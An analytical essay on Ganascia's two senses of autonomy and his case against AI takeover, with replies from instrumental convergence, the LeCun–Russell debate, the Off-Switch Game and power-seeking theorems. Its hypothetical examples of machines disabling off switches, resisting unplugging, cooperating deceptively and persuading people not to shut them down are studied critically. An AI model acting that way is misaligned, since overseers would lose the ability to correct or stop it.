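# Ganascia's two senses of autonomy and the fear of AI takeover

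## The two senses of autonomy in Ganascia's work

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (born 1955) is a French computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) at Sorbonne University in Paris and formerly chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national centre for scientific research. In an interview with La Réserve Magazine, *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, he said that he had studied both engineering and philosophy, and that analysing thought with machines let him combine the two. His short book *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017) asks in its subtitle whether we should fear AI. Part of his answer is that "autonomous" has two senses. Engineers use it for a machine that acts without a person stepping in, while philosophers use it for someone who chooses the laws and goals they live by. Ganascia holds that machines are autonomous only in the engineers'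 sense, and that people who expect AI to turn against humanity assume it is autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

### What the 2017 book sets out to refute

The singularity is a supposed point after which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. The term comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops behaving regularly. Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, trace its technological use to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of progress becoming too fast and too complex for people to anticipate. In the usual account, an AI learns indefinitely without human help, or builds a more capable AI, which in turn builds a more capable one. In 1993, Vernor Vinge expected the singularity by 2023, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil settled on 2045.

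In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. This might follow a singularity, though not everyone who predicts a singularity predicts a takeover. Kurzweil, for example, looks forward to people multiplying their own intelligence with technology. The physicist Stephen Hawking was among those who feared a takeover.

In *Intelligence artificielle*, a review for *Le Monde des Livres*, Céline Henne (2017) writes that Ganascia's book aims to expose the flaws in what the "merchants of catastrophe" say. She reports his objection that a prophecy has come to be taken for a scientific prediction, largely because of the standing of the people who make it. He also accuses them of confusing concepts, including autonomy. They all predict a move from "weak" AI, the kind that researchers now build, to a "strong" AI with consciousness. Weak AI is autonomous in the technical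 sense that a machine can make a decision alone. Strong AI would have autonomy in the philosophical sense and would give itself "the rules and the ends of its behaviour", in the book's phrase. Ganascia finds nothing in current research to justify predicting that leap.

### From self-governing cities to self-governing persons

A year later, Ganascia (2018) worked out the distinction at length in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, published in the French defence journal *Revue Défense Nationale*. He starts from the Greek words *autos* (oneself) and *nomos* (law or rule). Whatever is autonomous gives itself its own laws. The word first applied to a city or state with its own legislation. Eighteenth-century Enlightenment philosophers then extended it to people, who free themselves from religion and tradition and decide for themselves which maxims, or rules of conduct,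 to follow.

The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, which means being subject to laws or goals imposed from outside. A state is heteronomous when another state dictates its laws. Ganascia also calls a person heteronomous when hunger, thirst, pain or rage governs what they do, even though these urges are the person's own. He is following Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Immanuel Kant, for whom freedom is obedience to rules one has knowingly adopted. On this view, a person who always does whatever they please is a slave to the desire of the moment.

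Ganascia calls this kind of autonomy an ideal that nobody fully reaches, because circumstances cloud everyone's judgement at times. Disobeying instructions would not be enough to make a machine autonomous in this sense. For example, a car that swerved off its route because of a faulty sensor would be breaking its instructions without having adopted any rule of its own.

In the 2018 article, philosophical autonomy is the "first" sense and technical autonomy the "second", an order that matches the history of the word. In *Artificial intelligence: between myth and reality* (2018), an essay for the *UNESCO Courier*, Ganascia instead contrasts "moral autonomy" with "purely technological" autonomy as part of his argument that machines pose no existential threat.

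### The car and the swimming pool

Technical autonomy is a machine's capacity to go from taking in information to acting without human intervention. Ganascia thinks that calling this "autonomy" is a misuse of language and that the proper word is "automatism", from the Greek for something that moves by itself. Automatic behaviour in a person is a series of actions taken without a conscious decision, while in a machine it is a chain of material causes in which nobody outside intervenes.

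Ganascia's example is a car whose passenger wants to go to the swimming pool. A car with technical autonomy takes that destination as given and uses the information it has gathered to work out the sequence of actions that will get the passenger there. A car with philosophical autonomy could also revise the destination. It might refuse to go to the pool, on the pretext that parking there is awkward or that it has better things to do. Both cars drive themselves, and on most days an onlooker could not tell them apart.

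Ganascia adds that a car that refused to go where it was told would be useless, as would a weapon that chose its own targets, because owners could not predict what these machines would do and so could not use them for their own purposes. This seems slightly at odds with the opening of his article, where he observes that engineers call machines "autonomous" when their behaviour is both unpredictable and effective. The two remarks are compatible if the first concerns a machine's goal and the second concerns how it reaches that goal. A passenger does not need to know which streets the car will take, as long as it is going to the pool.

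Even so, uselessness gives people a reason not to build such a machine on purpose, but it does not show that one could never come about by accident. Ganascia's case therefore also depends on the claim that existing machines are not of this kind.

### Neither autonomous nor an agent

To support that claim he takes apart the phrase "autonomous agent", the usual name in AI for such machines. In the technical sense, an agent is anything with these parts:

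- sensors, which for a self-driving car might be cameras and a GPS receiver
- capacities for action, such as touches on the accelerator or brake, gear changes and small turns of the wheel
- decision procedures, the algorithms that pick actions to bring the car closer to its destination in the situation that the sensors report
- possibly goals, such as places to reach, or failing that a reward function, a rule that scores how well the agent is doing

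This definition is so broad that a thermostat comes close to meeting it. The car also uses AI techniques to help interpret the signals (for example, to tell a pedestrian from a road sign) and choose what to do.

An agent tries to choose the actions that maximize its expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …], where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. Technical autonomy means choosing actions while the reward function, the rule that produces these rewards, stays fixed, whereas philosophical autonomy would include choosing the reward function too. Ganascia says that today's agents act by themselves and choose their actions, but always to pursue goals that people have set. He says we should call them automata, based on the word's etymology.

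The word "agent" does not properly apply to machines either. In the philosophical theory of action, an agent is the origin of an action, as opposed to a thing moved by material forces. Ganascia puts machines in the second category because they carry out instructions that people wrote and amount to sequences of well-identified material causes. In his view, an autonomous agent is therefore neither properly autonomous nor properly an agent. He compares it to the knife in a joke by the eighteenth-century German writer and physicist Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, which has no blade and is missing its handle.

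This argument about agency seems weaker than the one about goals. Humans are made of matter too, and on a common view material causes underlie every decision a human driver makes. If material causes were enough to rule out agency in the car, they would also rule it out in the driver. The argument therefore needs some further difference between the two, and the one Ganascia's article offers is the ability to adopt maxims, which is philosophical autonomy again. The phrase about written instructions also fits a hand-coded program better than a system that has learned from data. Ganascia himself wrote in the *UNESCO Courier* that machine learning lets computers reprogramme themselves from their own experience. People still choose what the training rewards, so his point about goals may still hold, but it needs a different defence.

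Ganascia accepts the phrase "autonomous agent" because it is established and refers to real technology. He asks only that people understand which sense of autonomy they are using. He also gives an example in which a machine's technical autonomy supports a person's philosophical autonomy. A fighter pilot can black out under acceleration. An autopilot that holds heading and altitude until the pilot recovers has only technical autonomy, but it keeps the flight in line with what the pilot had decided to do, which makes the pilot more autonomous in the philosophical sense. For Ganascia, designing aids like this would be the real revolution in autonomy.

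### Similar lines drawn by others

Bruno Gransche draws much the same distinction in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024). He argues that "autonomy" is a metaphor when applied to machines, and that Kant had already extended the word metaphorically from states to persons. A technical system, in his view, is heteronomous because somebody designed it, however much it does unaided. His test for autonomy is the ability to make exceptions. A person can accept that a rule is valid for everyone and still decide not to follow it just now, which he thinks no robot could do. He gives his own example of a reluctant car, which does not want to go to Munich today and would rather rev its engine because the vibration is nice. He is also clearer than Ganascia about what human autonomy requires. Upbringing, society and biology condition everyone, but a person is still autonomous if they can accept or reject a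 given rule as their own. He sets aside as speculative the question of whether a machine might one day develop some equivalent of a will.

Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" autonomy (a different pair from weak and strong AI). A weakly autonomous system can choose and carry out actions under external goals, while a strongly autonomous one can set its own goals and values and act on them. Yamada agrees with Ganascia about existing technology, noting that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, designers normally fix the reward function in advance. But Yamada sees a continuous spectrum where Ganascia sees two different things under one name, and treats the strong end as something to engineer. The missing part would be a "self-modification function" that lets a system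 rebuild its standards for evaluating its own actions.

Yamada credits the distinction between weak and strong autonomy to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig. In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2019) finds the engineers' notion of autonomy "oddly weak" compared with Kant's idea of giving oneself the law, and calls the stronger capacity "full autonomy".

| Writer | Technical autonomy | Philosophical autonomy |
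|---|---|---|
| Ganascia, defence journal | "second" sense | "first" sense |
| Ganascia, *UNESCO Courier* | "purely technological" autonomy | "moral autonomy" |
| Yamada | weak autonomy | strong autonomy |
| Totschnig | autonomy as engineers use the word | full autonomy |

### Final and instrumental goals

The phrase "choosing its own goals" is ambiguous, because a robot can choose sub-goals without choosing its final goal. Andler and Khamassi (2026), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, describe robots that decide on sub-goals as well as actions, while a human still defines the final goal. If that goal is to become unbeatable at chess, a robot may work out, without specific instructions, that it should recharge its battery, then practise handling the pieces, and only then play.

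A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Becoming unbeatable is the chess robot's final goal, and a full battery is an instrumental one. Similarly, the car bound for the swimming pool might stop to recharge without changing its destination. Philosophical autonomy, as Ganascia describes it, concerns final goals, so a machine can come up with any number of instrumental goals by itself and still have only technical autonomy.

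Totschnig argues that an AI that developed a general understanding of the world and of itself, as people do, might well revise its final goal in the process. According to him, most of the literature on AI's long-term risks holds that a machine could not rationally do this, since giving up a goal is a poor way of achieving it. He claims only that such a change is possible in principle, not that anyone could build such a system now. Ganascia's statement that agents do not choose their own objectives was about the agents of 2018, so the two men need not disagree about the machines of that time.

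## Why Ganascia concludes that machines will not take over

Ganascia's case against an AI takeover rests on the distinction between technical and philosophical autonomy. He states it most briefly at the end of his essay for the UNESCO Courier's issue *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He sorts fears about AI into three groups: that machines will take people's work, that they will erode people's freedom and security, and that they will replace humanity altogether. He answers that work is changing rather than disappearing, and that freedom is safe so long as people stay vigilant about intrusions into their private lives. He rejects the third fear without conditions, writing that machines "pose no existential threat to humanity".

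### The argument in three steps

His reasoning takes up two sentences. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Machines pursue only the goals that people assign to them.
2. A machine could take over only if it set its own goals.
3. So machines pose no existential threat to humanity.

Ganascia states steps 1 and 3. He writes that machines "do not have a will of their own" and stay subject to the objectives people have given them. He does not state step 2. The reconstruction includes it because the conclusion does not follow without it, since a machine with no will of its own might still be dangerous for some other reason. Other writers do state the step. In *Autonomy*, a handbook chapter on the ethics of AI, Wheeler describes the idea that such threats arise only with a fully autonomous agent as a "guiding intuition".

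In the same essay, Ganascia grants that machines are overtaking human cognitive faculties in most fields. But he thinks a machine can become far better at reaching goals without coming any closer to choosing them, so new AI achievements do not by themselves count against his argument.

Step 1 is about present machines, but the fear of a takeover is about future ones. Even if every machine in 2018 kept to its assigned goals, a later one might not. Ganascia therefore needs a reason to think that machines with philosophical autonomy are not coming, and he gives two in his article in the defence journal.

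### Why nobody should expect such a machine

One reason is that a machine that ignored its owner's wishes would be useless. Ganascia thinks no remotely responsible soldier would use such a weapon. The way technologies spread strengthens this point. Armies and companies pay for machines they can direct, so those are the machines that sell and that engineers go on to improve. But this argument covers only machines that somebody builds on purpose, so his conclusion depends a good deal on his other claim, that nobody knows how to build a machine that ignores its owner's wishes.

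Ganascia writes that, given the state of AI, we have no idea how to construct a weapon with philosophical autonomy, or even what sort of thing it would be. This is a stronger claim than saying that it would be difficult. A crewed base on Mars is difficult to build, but engineers can at least draw one. If Ganascia is right, improving self-driving cars does not bring us closer to a car with a will of its own.

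Ganascia also offers an explanation for why so many people are afraid anyway. The press reports on "autonomous" cars, robots and weapons, which are autonomous in the engineers' sense. The public then worries that these machines will break free of their makers and turn on them, which would require autonomy in the philosophers' sense. People confuse the two senses because both go by the same word. This suggests that the existence of autonomous cars is no evidence that machines will take over, though it doesn't show that a takeover is impossible.

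Wheeler gives some reason to doubt that the two senses are so far apart. Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Boden, he treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A machine is more autonomous the more its experience shapes its inner mechanisms, the more those mechanisms organise themselves instead of following an outside design, and the more the machine can examine and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must arrive at a life-plan and revise it in light of evidence. He suggests that Bayesian inference, a standard technique for updating beliefs, might let a machine revise its values too. This falls far short of a design for such an agent, and he leaves open whether it would need consciousness. But if autonomy comes in degrees, engineers might approach the philosophical kind gradually, without having a theory of it.

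### Lethal autonomous weapons

Ganascia's test case is the lethal autonomous weapon, usually defined as a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. He thinks the ambiguity in this definition lies entirely in the verb "select".

Saying that a weapon "selects" its targets might mean that people fix the objective in advance (a tank, a man, a particular face) and the weapon fires at whatever matches. Such a weapon has only technical autonomy, and Ganascia sees nothing new in it. A landmine already selects its target and goes off without human intervention, generally without any AI. There are also said to be guns on the border between the two Koreas that sound an alarm, issue warnings and then fire when they detect movement, using only sensors and automatic mechanisms. Alternatively, "select" might mean that the weapon decides for itself what its targets should be. That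 would be a revolution in warfare, but nobody knows how to build such a weapon. Ganascia therefore considers the fear of a revolution poorly founded in both cases.

He had a particular document in mind. In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers released an open letter at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires, calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. By 2018 more than 3,700 researchers and 20,000 other people had signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”*, went through it almost line by line. They shared the signatories' unease but thought the science did not support the letter, for four reasons:

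- The notion of an autonomous weapon is obscure, and such weapons may not be feasible soon. If people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, a machine will not learn to do so from the same photographs.
- It is unclear why these weapons would be especially harmful. Nothing shows that they would be more precise than drones for assassinations, and people who wage dirty wars may not care about precision.
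- The comparisons with other weapons fail. Gunpowder and nuclear bombs increased firepower, whereas autonomy increases the distance between soldier and target, as the bow and the musket did. Nor did chemists as a profession shun chemical weapons: German and French chemists developed many of them, and the ban came from public horror after the First World War.
- Governments and armed forces were already discussing a ban.

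They also noticed that the letter's definition shortens one from the US Department of Defense, which covers weapons that select targets "once activated" and without "further" human intervention. The letter omits the quoted words, which make clear that a person starts the process.

Some of this is persuasive, but the doubts about feasibility are uneven. Ganascia and colleagues say nobody could assemble training data for certain criteria, including an individual's face. Yet in the *UNESCO Courier* that same year, Ganascia wrote that computers could accurately identify faces from among tens of millions.

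Distinguishing two senses of autonomy does little to answer what the signatories wrote. Their example was an armed quadcopter that hunts people who meet "certain pre-defined criteria", which is technical autonomy. They feared that such weapons would be cheap to mass-produce and would reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. In the defence journal, Ganascia attributes to them the belief that weapons will determine their own targets. The joint paper gives a better reading, in which they describe a change from a soldier who aims at a target to a rule that specifies targets in advance. The comparison with landmines is not very reassuring either, since landmines were harmful enough to prompt an international treaty against them, and they cannot go looking for people. If Ganascia's argument works, it shows that weapons will not decide to turn on humanity, but not how much harm they could do under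 orders.

### What Ganascia fears instead

He would probably agree with that last point, since his own worries are about people. In his interview with La Réserve Magazine he dismisses the "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator" but calls it realistic to be wary of certain political dangers. Democratic states have territories and strict rules, while the digital world gives enormous power to forces that answer to nobody. He worries about police using face recognition to track individuals or fine jaywalkers, and about memory implants, because whoever controlled the device could add or erase a person's memories. He insists that none of this is inevitable and that people remain free to use the technology well or badly. This fits with step 1, because if machines pursue only the goals people give them, it matters a great deal who sets those goals.

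Accidents are harder to fit into this account because they can happen without anyone misusing a machine or the machine rebelling. Wheeler, who finds the milder, technical kind of autonomy the more pressing concern, gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, and the engineers had left the car without automatic emergency braking.

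Ganascia's book, essay and articles on the subject date from 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT and the AI agents that followed it. In them he argues about the machines of that time, so they are not his verdict on the systems of 2026.

### Andler and Khamassi's more cautious version

The most similar recent argument is in Andler and Khamassi's chapter for a 2026 volume on emerging technologies. They distinguish "original" from "derived" autonomy. A robot submarine sent to fetch something from a wreck works out its own route and movements, but its autonomy is derived, because an operator decided to send it and a programmer wrote the instructions without which it would do nothing. Andler and Khamassi write that speculation about existential risk presupposes original autonomy, since an AI "would seem" to be a real danger only if it could decide, say, to attack humanity. This is a hedged version of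 step 2. They find it hard to give any substance to the idea that an AI could become autonomous in that way, and they consider fears that it will subjugate or eradicate humanity exaggerated.

But they concede more than Ganascia does. They think AI vastly more powerful than today's could arrive within years or decades, and that it might escape human control simply because nobody understood how it worked. They also believe that general intelligence, the ability to handle new problems of every kind, requires some autonomy.

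They illustrate this with a maze whose exit lies to the north, but the only way out begins with a long detour south. Engineers breed robots to solve it by keeping the best performers of each generation and varying their programs. If the engineers score robots on how close they get to the exit, those that head south do badly and drop out. If they add a bonus for trying new routes, some robots eventually get through. The engineers have to let the robots explore, but these robots, like the chess robot, choose only sub-goals.

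Andler and Khamassi define autonomy as the capacity to set one's own goals and call it necessary for general intelligence. They later say that only a fully autonomous AI would seem truly dangerous. A reader could conclude that a general intelligence, if AI companies ever build one, would be dangerous. This doesn't follow if general intelligence requires only the autonomy to choose sub-goals, and the maze suggests that this may be enough. But Andler and Khamassi also count finding new problems, as scientists and artists do, as part of intelligence, and that is harder to describe as a sub-goal of a task someone else has set.

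In their closing pages, on ethics, they cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that the more autonomy people give a machine, the greater the risk that it acts against human values. A robot designed to move an object as fast as possible may throw and break it. Military robots with very limited abilities have already injured and killed people by mistake. Like Ganascia, the two writers suspect that the real threat is a handful of very powerful people in charge of AI. They also cite Ganascia's charge that the industry's leaders have a marketing and political interest in sounding the alarm, because it makes them the experts whom governments must consult about regulation. That interest is a reason to check the leaders' claims, but it does not make the claims wrong.

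### Would a truly autonomous machine be dangerous?

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that a machine with philosophical autonomy would be the best kind to have, whereas so far everyone has assumed that it would be something to fear.

For Hooker, behaviour is action if it can be explained both by physical causes and by reasons, and anything capable of action is an agent. A mosquito's bite has only a chemical and biological explanation. Holding your breath to stop hiccups has a neurological explanation, but you also have reasons for doing it, since hiccups are annoying and people say this works. A household robot could be an agent even if its owner understood its program completely, provided it could give reasons for its behaviour, such as that it had left the dishes because its mechanic had found rust in its joints. Unlike Ganascia's account, Hooker's allows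 something to be an agent even when its behaviour has material causes.

Hooker then argues that reasons have to hold for everyone. If convenience justifies one agent in lying, it justifies every agent in lying whenever that is convenient. But then nobody would believe the lies, so telling them would be pointless. The liar's reasons undermine themselves, so Hooker says they cannot explain the lie as an action. The same goes for an agent that overrides the ethical plans of others, since it endorses others overriding its own plans for the same reasons. If this is right, a truly autonomous machine would not take over, even from people much less intelligent than itself.

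This is partly true by definition, because a machine that seized power would not count as autonomous in Hooker's sense. The definition would not protect people from such a machine. Hooker accepts that attempts to build autonomous machines would sometimes produce "clever scoundrels" and that people would need safeguards. Kantian autonomy involves both choosing one's own goals and basing that choice on reasons valid for everyone. Ganascia's example of a car that has better things to do than drive to the swimming pool involves only the choice of goals. Hooker gives people a reason not to fear a perfectly Kantian machine, but his argument does not cover a machine that chose its own goals without regard for consistency.

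### Could an AI come to change its goals?

Totschnig challenges step 1, though only for future machines. He accepts that a self-driving car cannot come to doubt its goal, because it learns only about road traffic. But he argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world could have reason to give up its final goal, contrary to the usual view, because an agent's goals are not separate from its beliefs.

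What a goal means to an agent depends on how it understands the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI that has the goal of making paper clips and turns the whole universe into them. Totschnig takes up Steve Petersen's question of whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. The AI would have to decide. Technical definitions would not settle such questions for good, because they rest on scientific theories, and theories change. For example, a goal that mentioned phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would puzzle anyone who had to carry it out today.

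Totschnig also thinks that a general AI would understand what goals are. It would know that an agent has reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it, and it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. He calls this argument incontrovertible, but it seems to be the weaker of the two. An agent could know that nothing justifies a goal and still want it, just as people who learn that evolution gave them their taste for sugar usually keep it.

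The argument about meaning does not depend on that assumption, and it is enough to raise a difficulty for Ganascia. A machine could keep the goal people assigned it in name and still end up doing something they never intended. Totschnig counts this as full autonomy "for all practical purposes". Ganascia could reply that misreading an instruction is not the same as giving oneself a law, but the difference might not matter to the people affected.

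All this is speculative, and Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig's paper on a research-ethics blog, asks whether it makes sense to look for the right human self-image to project onto future AI. Totschnig concludes that both the fear of a paper-clip AI and the hope of keeping a human-level or superhuman AI under control are unfounded. His opponents create a different problem for Ganascia. Bostrom and others expect an advanced AI to keep the final goal that people gave it, much as in step 1, but still fear a catastrophe.

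## The reply from instrumental goals

Ganascia's argument depends on the premise that a machine could take over only if it set its own goals (step 2). The best-known reply to this premise is that a machine that never questions its assigned goal may still resist people, because resisting them helps it reach that goal. The writers who developed this reply were not answering Ganascia. Two of the three classic statements of it appeared years before his book, and they are aimed at the general belief that a machine with a harmless goal must be harmless.

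### Harmless goals and harmful means

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes several "drives" that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers counteract them. They include protecting itself, acquiring resources and keeping its goals unchanged. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Nobody has given it a wish to survive, but it can't play chess once it is unplugged, so letting someone unplug it would serve its goal very badly. Omohundro expects such a robot to act like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" by resisting being unplugged, copying itself onto other machines and stealing resources.

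Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made this into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. The thesis is that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that places no value on its own survival may still have a reason to survive, because it can do more for its goal if it exists. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good reasons to do it.

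He also argues that good behaviour could be misleading. A machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced more decimals. If it expected to produce more by destroying humanity, it would change its behaviour at once, even though its goal had stayed the same.

The most quoted version, from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. All these machines have only technical autonomy. They reason the same way as Andler and Khamassi's chess robot, which recharges its battery before it plays, except that here people are in the way.

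### The car and its off switch

Ganascia's car can illustrate how this works. Suppose that the car values arriving at the swimming pool at 1 and values nothing else. There is a 10% chance that the passenger will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it is certain to arrive. The car could disable the switch before setting off, but tampering with its own wiring would lower its chance of arriving by 2 percentage points. Its options are then worth:

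- leaving the switch alone: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- disabling the switch: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

A car that simply maximizes expected value disables the switch, but it hasn't changed its destination, so by Ganascia's test it is still the obedient car.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of a shutdown and *c* is how much disabling the switch reduces the chance of arrival, the car disables the switch whenever *p* > *c*. With a 1% chance of a shutdown, it would leave the switch alone. This result assumes that the car can predict the shutdown, can prevent it, and has no goal except arriving. An ordinary route planner fails the first two assumptions because it represents roads and traffic but not its own off switch. The example therefore does not contradict what Ganascia wrote about the cars of 2018. It concerns machines that have more information about the world and more ways to act on it, and a machine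 could have both without choosing its final goal.

Designers can try to remove the third assumption. If they make the car count disabling the switch as a loss of *k*, it disables the switch only if *p* > *c* + *k*. If *k* is 0.1, disabling is worth 0.88 and the car leaves the switch alone.

### LeCun and Russell on safeguards

A public exchange in 2019 was mainly about whether people could rely on such safeguards. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written in *Scientific American* that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the discussion that followed.

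Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that nobody had built hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct into the robot.

LeCun replied that this would matter only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Cars without brakes would kill people too, he said, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He added that the robot would have no reason to survive once the coffee arrived, and that designers could add new terms to its objective if problems came up. He also said that a machine built only to neutralize a rogue one would win if it had similar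 computing power. Zador objected that attacking humans is risky because they may retaliate. In terms of the car, Zador thought *c* would usually be large, and LeCun thought *k* would be easy to add.

Russell answered Zador that changing the problem does not refute the solution. Zador had also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid. On safeguards, he said people put the wrong objectives into powerful systems all the time. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook no longer maximized clicks, and Russell took this as proof that the company had once given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could point out that Facebook fixed the mistake, but unlike Facebook's software, a machine with the drives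 Omohundro describes would try to prevent the fix.

Omohundro also doubts that designers can block bad behaviour one rule at a time. He suggests that a machine given a revulsion to modifying itself might build other machines to run the modified program. If the car were penalised for disabling its off switch, it could still persuade its passenger not to use the switch. These examples are a reason to doubt simple safeguards, but they don't show that every safeguard would fail.

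Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem, while Russell did not accept the remaining risk. LeCun argued that competent designers would prevent a machine from resisting people. This defence differs from Ganascia's, since LeCun never argued that a machine would have to choose its own goals before it could resist.

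### When a machine would leave the switch alone

Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, models this with a robot and a human. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. It tries to get the best result for the human, but it does not know how good its planned action would be.

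Suppose the car assigns probability 0.6 to its passenger still wanting to go to the pool, and 0.4 to the passenger having changed their mind. Driving on is worth +1 to the passenger in the first case and −2 in the second. The passenger knows which case is true and would switch the car off in the second.

| The car's choice | Passenger wants to go (0.6) | Passenger does not (0.4) | Expected value |
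|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on regardless | +1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the passenger decide | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The car does best by leaving the decision to the passenger. If *U* is the value of the action to the passenger, deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting, E[*U*], or of switching off, 0. This holds whatever the car believes, as long as the passenger always decides correctly.

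The advantage disappears if the robot is certain that its action is good, since the human then has nothing to add. Human error can also make deferring the worse choice. Suppose the car is 95% sure that the passenger wants to go, and the passenger presses the wrong button a fifth of the time. Driving on is worth 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, but deferring is worth only 0.76 − 0.02 = 0.74, so the car serves the passenger better by bypassing them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. So uncertainty makes a machine easier to correct only if the machine is unsure enough of its own judgement and treats human judgement as reliable enough.

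Ganascia's distinction puts the car that defers in the same category as the car that disables its switch, although only the car that defers is easy to stop. People chose the final goal of both, so neither has more philosophical autonomy than the other. The car that disables its switch has a fixed destination as its goal, while the car that defers aims for whatever the passenger really wants.

### How many goals favour staying on?

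The coffee robot and the car show that an assigned goal can give a machine a reason to resist people, but not how many goals would do so or that the resistance would go as far as a takeover. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to make the claim about many goals precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and a discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state *s* as

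POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals.

They proved that a state with more options has at least as much power under most reward functions. A state has "more options" than another if its possible futures include a copy of the other's, once the states are relabelled. They also proved that moving towards more options is optimal at least as often as moving towards fewer, provided no other action leads to the same regions. "Most" means that if you shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the larger set of options as the smaller.

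Suppose that an agent can either shut down for good or go through a door and settle in one of two rooms, and that only its final position matters. There are six ways to distribute three different rewards among the three places, and in four of them the highest reward is behind the door. Shutdown tends to be optimal under fewer distributions because it is a single state that leads nowhere else. The link between power and optimality is not true by definition, however, since the paper includes a counterexample in which an action that leads to more power is not more likely to be optimal.

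Turner later criticised the 2019 debate in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, writing that "confusion hangs thick in the air" because both sides overlooked the role of the task environment. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems' dependence on the environment is one of their weaknesses. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there. Either this easily solves the problem, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states was never a good way to predict what the agent would do.

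Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. He didn't narrowly avoid becoming a criminal just because there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Training likewise does not produce goals at random.

Thorstad's third objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

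These objections seem strong against the claim that almost any advanced AI would seek power, but they do less to defend step 2. The calculation about the car starts from a known goal, so it involves no counting or shuffling. The bank example is relevant to that calculation, because Thorstad's other values work like the penalty *k*. Whether an AI would have such values, and give them enough weight, depends on how people build and train it.

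Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks how an agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom expected, another towards keeping the same desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but denies that disempowering humans would necessarily do that. For example, it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

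Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can always do nothing, which has much the same outcome as being destroyed.

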